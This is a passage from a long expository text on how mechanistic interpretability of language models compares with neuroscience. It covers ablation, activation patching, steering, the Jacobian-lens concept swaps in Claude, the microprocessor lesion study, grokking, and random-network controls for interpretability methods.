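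Switching between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's software for graphics processors had a larger effect, shifting the model's activations (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) by 1 to 5%. A shift that size probably wouldn't hide a strongly active feature, but it could change the result for one near a cut-off. Researchers who want to reproduce someone else's activations exactly need to know the software versions as well as the weights.

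A researcher with a private copy of an open-weight model can arrange this easily. Running one prompt at a time on the same machine is usually enough. Customers of a closed model lack this control, and as Hydari and Iqbal note, the provider can update the model or the computers it runs on.

### When a repeated result doesn't generalise

An exact rerun confirms what a network did with one input but provides no evidence about a slightly different input. Even a change of wording can lead researchers to find a different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, makes a verb agree with its subject. The researchers traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and found that the circuits fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits within a group shared many connections, but circuits from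 different groups had almost none in common. A researcher who used only one template would not find the other circuit, no matter how many times they reran the experiment.

Other evidence is more reassuring about wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate pieces of text. In one test, where models judged whether one sentence followed from another, the researchers reworded the instruction and traced the circuit again. The overlap, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 74.9%, so two circuits of 200 connections shared about 171. Circuits traced from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65 to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%.

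Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit no more than choosing different examples did, though different examples changed it quite a lot. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise found that circuits were more stable when researchers paraphrased the prompts than when they resampled the data. The GPT-2 result may look more dramatic because it came from comparing circuits for single prompts with different sentence structures, whereas the rating study changed only the instruction. Researchers have to vary the input to find out how far either result extends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends testing findings with paraphrases, different random seeds, and small changes to the method's settings.

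A finding is also tied to one version of a model. A neuron's index identifies the same thing only in copies with the same weights. A separately trained network may have no equivalent at that position, and if a developer trains the same model further, the neuron may keep its function, change it or lose it. A developer who finds no sign of deception in one version therefore has to look again after an update. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old file and compare it with the new one, but outsiders who study a closed model can rerun an old version only while the company keeps it available.

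## Changing internal values to test causes

A neural network can repeat a run exactly, so a researcher can change one internal value, run the same input again and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A researcher can't do this with an MRI scanner. fMRI can show that a brain region becomes active when people speak, but that activity might result from speaking without contributing to it. To find out whether speech depends on the region, researchers have to interfere with the region itself.

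### Interfering with a brain

The oldest evidence of this sort comes from brain injuries. When a stroke or a bullet destroys part of the brain, doctors work out what the patient can no longer do. These lesions taught neurologists a great deal about language, but they are permanent, they seldom stop at the edge of a region, and researchers may not inflict them on people.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation is reversible and safe enough for volunteers. An experimenter holds a coil against the scalp, and its magnetic pulses induce brief currents in the cortex underneath, which can make a thumb twitch or interrupt speech. The pulses mainly reach the surface of the brain and affect a patch of roughly a square centimetre or more. By Logothetis's figure of up to 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre, a square centimetre would have up to 10 million neurons beneath it.

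Electrodes are more precise. During brain surgery, a surgeon can apply a small current to one point and ask what the patient notices, although the current also excites nerve fibres that only pass through that point. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with electrodes, lesions and drugs that silence neurons have established that neurons which respond to faces contribute to seeing faces.

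With optogenetics, experimenters can use light to switch a single type of cell on or off, and time the change to within thousandths of a second. Because the method requires genetic modification and an optical fibre in the brain, researchers use it almost entirely on animals.

Researchers can alter an artificial network without surgery, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists some early examples. One team removed trees or windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off neurons. Another stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. A third rewrote a large piece of a network from scratch and inserted it into the model.

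### Readable patterns that do no work

Full recordings don't remove the need for such experiments. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied small models that reason in "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that a model feeds back into itself instead of writing out its working. Earlier researchers had examined one of these models, Coconut, as it solved puzzles that require following links through a graph. Its latent thoughts looked like a search that considered several routes at once and gradually settled on the right one.

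Aswal and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same sequence of lessons but without the feedback, and the search-like pattern appeared there too. When they removed the latent thoughts from Coconut, its accuracy on the graph puzzles fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The accuracy of a version trained on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. So the search-like pattern appeared in the task where removing the latent thoughts made almost no difference to accuracy.

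### Ablation, patching and steering

Removing part of a network's activity to see what changes is called ablation. In its simplest form, the researcher replaces an activation a with zero, or with ā, its average over many inputs:

a → 0 or a → ā

The average is often the better choice. If a neuron normally stays between 4 and 6, a zero does more than remove information about the input, because it also feeds later layers a number they never encounter in ordinary use. Researchers can also ablate a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons or other activations. If h is the full list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, they subtract however much of h lies along v:

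h → h − (h · v) v

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another run. Take the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a second prompt that mentions Oakland instead, so that the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. The researcher saves the activations from the Dallas run (the "clean" run), starts the Oakland run (the "corrupted" one) and inserts the saved values at one place. The usual measure is how much of the clean output comes back:

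share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "Austin" outscores "Sacramento" by 4 points in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run. If a patch at one layer gives "Austin" a lead of 2.5, the patch restores (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 75%, of the difference between the runs. That layer probably carries much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Aswal and colleagues compare all the probabilities for the next token instead of two scores. Their measure is

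1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, here the clean run's. A value of 1 means the patch restored the clean output completely, 0 means it did nothing, and a negative value means it made matters worse.

Ablation tests whether a network can manage without a value, while patching tests whether the network uses the value when it is there, so their results can differ. One variant of Coconut, trained with its lessons partly out of order, scored 30.8% on arithmetic with its latent thoughts and 39.1% without them. Yet when Aswal and colleagues patched all its thoughts from a clean run into a corrupted one, they restored more of the clean output than by patching anywhere else. The thoughts evidently influenced the answers, but on balance they made them worse.

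Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

h → h + αv

A larger α strengthens the effect, and a negative one suppresses whatever v represents. Golden Gate Claude was a strong form of steering. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give a more selective example in the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They added the direction for "lightning" while Claude processed the user's message. Claude named lightning when it came to describe the thought, not earlier in its reply. Across many concepts, it named the planted one in most trials.

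### Replacing a spider with an ant

The same study includes an unusually clear test of whether a network uses an intermediate step it doesn't state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. It presumably had to identify the animal as a spider first, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues first needed a direction for "spider". They worked out how a tiny change to the activations at a given layer, written hₗ, would change the activations at the end of the network, for the current token and for later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

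Jₗ = average of ∂h(final) / ∂hₗ

The network has a fixed table of weights that turns its final activations into a score for each token. Multiplying that table by Jₗ gives one direction per token at layer l. Moving the activations slightly along the "spider" direction makes the network more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. When they applied it to the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers.

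They then exchanged the spider for an ant. The computer estimates how much of each direction the activations contain, say 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, and swaps the amounts. With s and t for the two amounts, the formula is

h → h + (t − s) v(spider) + (s − t) v(ant)

In this example, the swap removes 4 units of the spider direction, adds 4 of the ant direction, and changes nothing else. The researchers applied it at every token position. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant, although the researchers had not inserted a 6.

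A similar swap changed a rhyme. Claude had continued a line ending in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

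Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the expected one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results for an intervention that alters two directions, but it still failed in 30% to 46% of trials, depending on the model.

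The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", and the direction for "ant" some "6", so that swapping them changes the answer directly, without any reasoning about legs. To check this, the researchers compared the animal swap with a swap of the answers themselves, applied at different depths. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, at the median. If the animal directions had worked only by carrying the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

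The researchers also ran controls to test whether the lens directions matter more than other traces of the same concept. For 90 prompts, they built a separate representation of the middle step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation.

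| What the researchers exchanged | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The lens part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens values held at their original levels | 6% |

The small lens part therefore had most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder acts largely through the lens directions. Later layers can compute the new concept from the remainder and add it to the lens part, and holding the lens values fixed prevents this.

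The swap also worked across several questions. When the researchers exchanged France for China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, Claude gave the right answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Success depended heavily on the subject. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words.

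The number words may have failed because Claude calculates with small numbers somewhere the lens does not reach, or because it represents the numbers along different directions from the words. The lens also handles one token at a time, which is awkward for longer words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that "photo" could begin "photoperiodism" or another word. Gurnee and colleagues built separate directions for whole words and used them to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven. Claude then answered "German" when asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*.

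In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write that this kind of swap "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Neel Nanda, whose response appears alongside theirs, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from a different company. On some of those prompts, though, exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the middle step. The timing result is therefore reasonable evidence of a separate middle step in general, but it doesn't guarantee one in every prompt.

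### When later components compensate

Later parts of a network can also partly undo an intervention. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removed individual attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Later components made up for some of the loss. The amount of this self-repair varies from one input to the next, as Hu and colleagues note, so a researcher can't correct for it by the same amount each time.

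Some self-repair happens because a language model rescales its final activations to a standard size before it scores the possible next tokens. Suppose the activations are two numbers, 6 and 8, and the 6 favours the right answer. Their length is 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²), and dividing by it turns the 6 into 0.6. If we remove a component that contributed 2 to each number, the pair becomes 4 and 6. Dividing the 4 by the old length would give 0.4, but the new length is only about 7.2, which gives 0.55, so the rescaling hides most of the loss. In a real network, where the activations contain thousands of numbers, removing one head changes the length far less, and other components have to compensate more.

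Brains can compensate too. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that helps mice prepare a movement, with one copy in each half of the brain. When the experimenters briefly silenced one copy during the wait before a movement, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently, either copy could maintain the plan for the movement and restore the other. Silencing only one would have led the experimenters to underestimate how much the plan depended on the pair.

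A small effect after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers can remove several components together, as in the mice, or hold later values at their original levels, as Gurnee and colleagues did. But holding many values fixed can put the network into a combination of states that no ordinary input would produce.

### Patches that open an unused route

Patching can have the opposite fault and make an unimportant part of a network seem essential. Imagine a tiny network that copies its input x to its output by way of three neurons:

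a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = (0 × a) + (2 × b) + (1 × c)

Only neuron c determines the output. Neuron a changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, while b could affect it strongly but is always 0. An input of 1 gives activations (a, b, c) of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

A researcher now runs the network on input 1 and patches in values from the run on input 5, but only along the direction that raises a and b equally. The runs differ by 4 in a and by 0 in b. Along the combined direction, this becomes a change of 2 in each, so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1). The output is (0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5, so the patch appears to succeed perfectly, even though the researcher never changed c. The patch used the difference in a to activate b, a route the network never uses.

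Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They used a toy network of this kind and also found examples in real language models. In a reply the next year, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that explanations most researchers find sensible would also count as illusions under this definition, and they attributed the real examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The arithmetic of the toy network isn't in dispute. Researchers can check for the problem by deleting the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and patching again. In the toy network, that leaves only b, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing.

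The spider experiment could have this problem too. The lens selects directions for their influence on the output, and some of that influence could run through routes the network seldom uses. Nanda warns in his commentary that the lens's errors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because adding an imperfect direction also adds its errors. The swap also creates an unusual state, in which an ant replaces the spider but everything else about the web-spinning animal stays the same. However, the France-to-China swap changed the answers appropriately for questions about capitals, languages and continents, which an accidental route to one answer would be unlikely to do.

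### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Patching can also test a whole proposed algorithm. The researcher hypothesizes the steps a network carries out and looks for a mapping between its activations and the values in those steps. If the mapping is right, changing the activations mapped to a value should have the same effect as changing that value in the algorithm.

This test can become too easy to pass if the mapping between the network's activations and the proposed algorithm's values is too flexible. Each input usually produces a different pattern of activations, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from the pattern and calculate whatever the algorithm would have produced. It can also translate a changed value back into a pattern that makes the network give the required output. The network can then pass every test without using the algorithm.

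Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under fairly mild assumptions, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested such mappings on language models with random weights, using the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task at all, but the mappings still matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy.

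Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple mappings, such as straight directions, though they then have to assume the network stores its concepts that way. The spider swap is fairly safe from the objection because it only adds and subtracts along two directions, which Gurnee and colleagues calculated from ordinary text without fitting them to the question about legs.

### Relevance and role

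Even a sound intervention may not show what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the job it performs.

In zebra finches, which are small songbirds, suddenly silencing a particular brain region disrupts singing at once. Destroying the region permanently also impairs singing, but the singing later recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate disruption to downstream circuits abruptly losing their normal input. The sudden experiment alone would suggest that the region is essential to producing the song. The region is causally relevant in both experiments, but the recovery shows that its role can't simply be to produce the song.

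Ablation in an artificial network is always sudden, because the remaining weights don't change. The nearest equivalent to the finch's recovery would be to remove a component, train the network further and see whether the ability returns. Researchers who only ablate and measure could easily mistake a component that others have come to depend on for the one that does the job. Neuroscientists have made a related point by lesioning a computer chip.

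Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and where it should not. Gurnee and colleagues did something like this with passages in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every case, and they replaced it with "French" in Claude's activations. Claude then said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently used the stored word to answer questions about the language but relied on it little when writing in that language.

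The role of a concept can also differ between layers. In another experiment, Claude read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers ablated the direction for the implied concept late in the middle layers, Claude became less likely to say the word under either instruction. When they ablated it early in the middle layers, Claude could still name the concept, but it said the word about five times as often when told to name something else. Suppressing a different concept from the same category by the same amount had a smaller effect. The early copy of "France" seems to help Claude avoid saying the word, and the late copy seems to help Claude say it.

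## Complete data without an explanation: the microprocessor test

It is hard to judge how much complete access to a neural network helps us understand it when nobody already knows how the network works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

### A chip in place of a brain

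The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches for electric current. An earlier team had stripped the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections between the transistors. A simulator based on this map can run the original games. It outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and produces the same result every time.

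Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator ran at roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed and had no joystick, so they couldn't play the games and studied the chip as it started each one up.

Most computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

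### One transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording mimicked brain lesions by forcing every transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The chip's transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, even if damage to one of them stops Donkey Kong and nothing else. Jonas and Kording say it is "grossly misleading" to call such a transistor a Donkey Kong transistor. The chip came out six years before the game, so nobody can have designed any part of it for Donkey Kong.

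An imaginary case shows how a general-purpose transistor could look specific to one game. An eight-bit adder needs some of its transistors only when a carry reaches the highest bit. It would need them to add 70 and 60, because the total exceeds 127, but not to add 20 and 30. If those transistors were faulty, a game that needed the larger sum while starting up would fail, but a game that needed only the smaller one would start normally.

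The counts are also uncertain. A transistor that is stuck on can disturb its neighbours in a way that a missing one would not, so some of the 1,560 may be less essential than they appeared in the experiment. Some of the 1,565 that seemed harmless to disrupt may matter after a game's first picture.

### Signals that resembled a brain's

Jonas and Kording next treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. They plotted how often each transistor "fired" against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. Neuroscientists use this kind of plot, called a tuning curve, to show, for example, that a cell in the visual system responds most to vertical lines. A few transistors fired much more often at a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably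 reflect differences between stages of the game. If a routine runs mostly while the screen is dark, its transistors will seem to respond to darkness.

They also averaged the switching of all the transistors in each region, much as an fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons. The averages looked much like brain recordings, with a similar mix of fast and slow fluctuations and different rhythms in each region. Some neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms help brain regions communicate. In the chip, they are side effects of the computation and reveal little about how information flows, but a scientist who had only the pooled signals could not have known that.

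Some of the analyses did find real features of the design. One method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

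Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Two followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised these matches by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has a list of such signals for a brain or a language model.

### The argument, premise by premise

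The study supports a short argument about access and understanding:

1. Jonas and Kording had a full recording, exact repetition and free intervention.
2. Standard methods of analysis did not recover the chip's design.
3. Full recording, exact repetition and free intervention are therefore not enough for understanding.

Jonas and Kording had this access but used only part of it. They could have written short programs that made the chip perform one operation at a time. They decided against this partly because nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent with a language model by choosing suitable prompts, so the experiment was a harder test than those researchers normally face.

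Whether the analysis failed depends on what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording wanted an account of how small parts combine to carry out a computation, and by that standard a few correct links between regions are not nearly enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding more practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A person can use the simulator to predict everything the chip will do without knowing what an adder is. Likewise, anyone with the weights can predict a neural network's output by running the network, without knowing its mechanisms.

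Kording returned to this problem with Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that researchers have all of a trained network's weights and fully understand the few lines of code that trained it, but lack a compact description of how the trained network works.

The conclusion follows if it means that access does not guarantee understanding, since one counterexample is enough. It doesn't follow that access is useless, because nobody could have built the simulator without the complete wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording also don't think neuroscientists are incapable of understanding the chip, only that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

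### Objections to the experiment

The study divided neuroscientists even before its publication. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop told Jonas they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have many circuits that can compensate for one another, and that brains, unlike chips, do not separate software from hardware.

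His point about software is a good one, because the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored outside the processor and no study of the processor alone could have explained the game. A neural network is more like a brain in this respect, because its weights both store what it has learned and determine how the network uses it.

Critics could also object that Jonas and Kording used general methods that look for patterns in any data, and Medical Xpress (2017) notes that they did not try every available method. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, proposes a more systematic approach. An experimenter could apply voltages to one transistor and measure its response, then study small groups to find the logic gates, and then test larger circuits such as an adder. The wiring diagram would show how the parts connect. This would probably work for the chip, because engineers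 designed it in modules. Benster admits that nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules as neatly, and the same uncertainty applies to a trained network.

Jonas and Kording concede that the games were poor tests of single operations. Damage to a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same sum over and over. The hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis. They think a correct one would have been fairly easy to check, since anyone who knew that processors have adders could have searched for one. An adder for a single binary digit takes two digits and a carry, so there are only eight possible inputs to try.

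### Addition on a circle

In one small network, complete access did lead to a full explanation, because researchers found the right mathematical idea. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network they studied had a single layer and worked with 113 numbers. These run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7.

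The network turns each number into an angle, so that addition becomes rotation around a circle. For inputs a and b, it calculates the cosine and sine of wa and wb, where w is the size of one step around the circle. It then combines them, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

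sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. But with a step of 1/113 of a turn, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several step sizes. With a step of 40/113 of a turn, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for the wrong one. Networks of this kind typically use between three and eight step sizes, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

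Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm in both the weights and the activations, and confirmed it by removing particular step sizes from the calculation. They could then explain grokking, the puzzling process in which the network memorised its training examples early on but became able to solve new sums much later and quite suddenly. They measured how much of the circular algorithm was present at each stage and found that it had been growing gradually before the sudden improvement. The network's answers improved abruptly only as it removed the memorised solutions.

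The explanation doesn't necessarily apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task. When researchers looked for simple rotations in networks that multiply, they found a confusing mixture of every possible step size, and the algorithm looked much less interpretable.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to the researchers' choice of mathematics. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of the same number. When counting returns to 0 after 6, for example, 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7) and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. The researchers already had the weights, but they saw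 that the network was using a few clear step sizes only when they arranged the numbers by exponent.

These successes support Jonas and Kording's view that a good hypothesis matters more than additional data. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable subject because mathematicians worked out the relevant theory long ago, while nobody has a comparable theory of how to write a persuasive letter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) expresses optimism that researchers can reverse-engineer artificial networks completely, partly because experiments on them are fast and exact, but predicts that this will take as much effort as interpreting biological ones.

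### The wiring of a worm and a fly

Biologists also have complete wiring diagrams, with mixed results. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring was mapped long ago, as a case where the diagram did not by itself explain the animal's behaviour. The diagram leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and some chemical signals travel outside the mapped connections. The chip's wiring, by contrast, was enough to simulate it because its transistors all work in the same known way.

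Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain from its wiring diagram. They used the same simple model for every neuron and used each neuron's chemical transmitter to infer whether it excited or inhibited others. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and neurons needed to start feeding. They confirmed other predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies.

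In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They filled in the unknown properties of its cells and connections by training the network to detect movement. Its predicted activity for individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

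Both teams knew which behaviour or ability they wanted to explain, and the second team built it into the training. The fly results are therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram is useful to someone who has a hypothesis about what the circuit is for, but weaker evidence that anyone could work out its function from the wiring alone.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If each voxel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, testing 10,000 voxels will produce about ten false alarms even when no voxel is responding.

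*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) reports a version of this problem in interpretability. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These methods include probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations, and the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues used to match random language models to an algorithm.

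*Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the probability of doing as well as the trained network by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to BERT, an early language model, using probes that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

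Random networks do well here because they scramble information without destroying it. A word such as "wonderful" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers turn it into another list that a probe can learn to recognise. A successful probe may have found information that was already in the input. Trained networks still did better than random ones in some tests. In a different model, probes could locate places on a map partly from the initial values for the places' names, but they did clearly better with the last trained layers than with random ones.

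*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features each, on trained and random networks. A language model described what each feature responded to, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which words in new text the feature would respond to. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for larger models. They fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the test could at least detect a complete absence of structure.

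The features still differed. Those in random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while later layers of trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should. The usual scores didn't measure this difference. A high score for a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that it has found something the network learned, unless researchers also report the score for a random network.

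Neuroscientists have no equivalent of this control. They can shuffle their data or scan a dead fish, but they can't randomise every synapse in a living brain while keeping its anatomy. Anyone with a network's weights can randomise them with a few lines of code. Olah's list of advantages over neuroscience doesn't include this one, though it may be among the most useful, because the control can expose a false explanation even when nobody knows the true one.

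### Networks with a known algorithm

A random network can show that a method finds explanations where there are none. To test whether a method finds the right explanation, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know, just as Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, builds such networks. A researcher writes a short program, for example to sort a list, and Tracr translates it into a transformer's weights without training. Another researcher can then analyse the network and compare their explanation with the program.

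Networks built this way are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may pass the test and still fail on a real language model. Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in *InterpBench* (2024). They trained chosen parts of each network to carry out a known algorithm and kept the other parts from affecting the output. The resulting weights are closer to those of an ordinary network, and the researchers still know which parts carry out the algorithm.

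Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted known features in artificial activations instead of building a whole network. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder could find them. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best kind recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%.

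All four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in those more realistic activations, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good sign. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, keeping some of the autoencoders' components close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

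Even a completely known network can have more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers listed 56 logical formulas that give the right outputs and found that four could be mapped onto the network's internal values.

Better experiments can sometimes decide between rival explanations. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if a researcher removes either A or B alone, so one team could report that A is the circuit and another that B is. But if they set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which an explanation based on B alone cannot account for. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so the explanation must include both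 neurons. In a large network, researchers seldom know in advance which changes will distinguish between explanations.

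## Superposition: why a complete recording is still hard to read

To make sense of a network's activations, researchers have to divide them into parts they can interpret separately. Olah compares this to working out what a running program has stored in memory. Most bytes represent a single thing, such as one letter of a name, so a reverse engineer can study them one by one. A network would be much easier to read if each of its neurons also represented a single thing.

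### Neurons with several meanings

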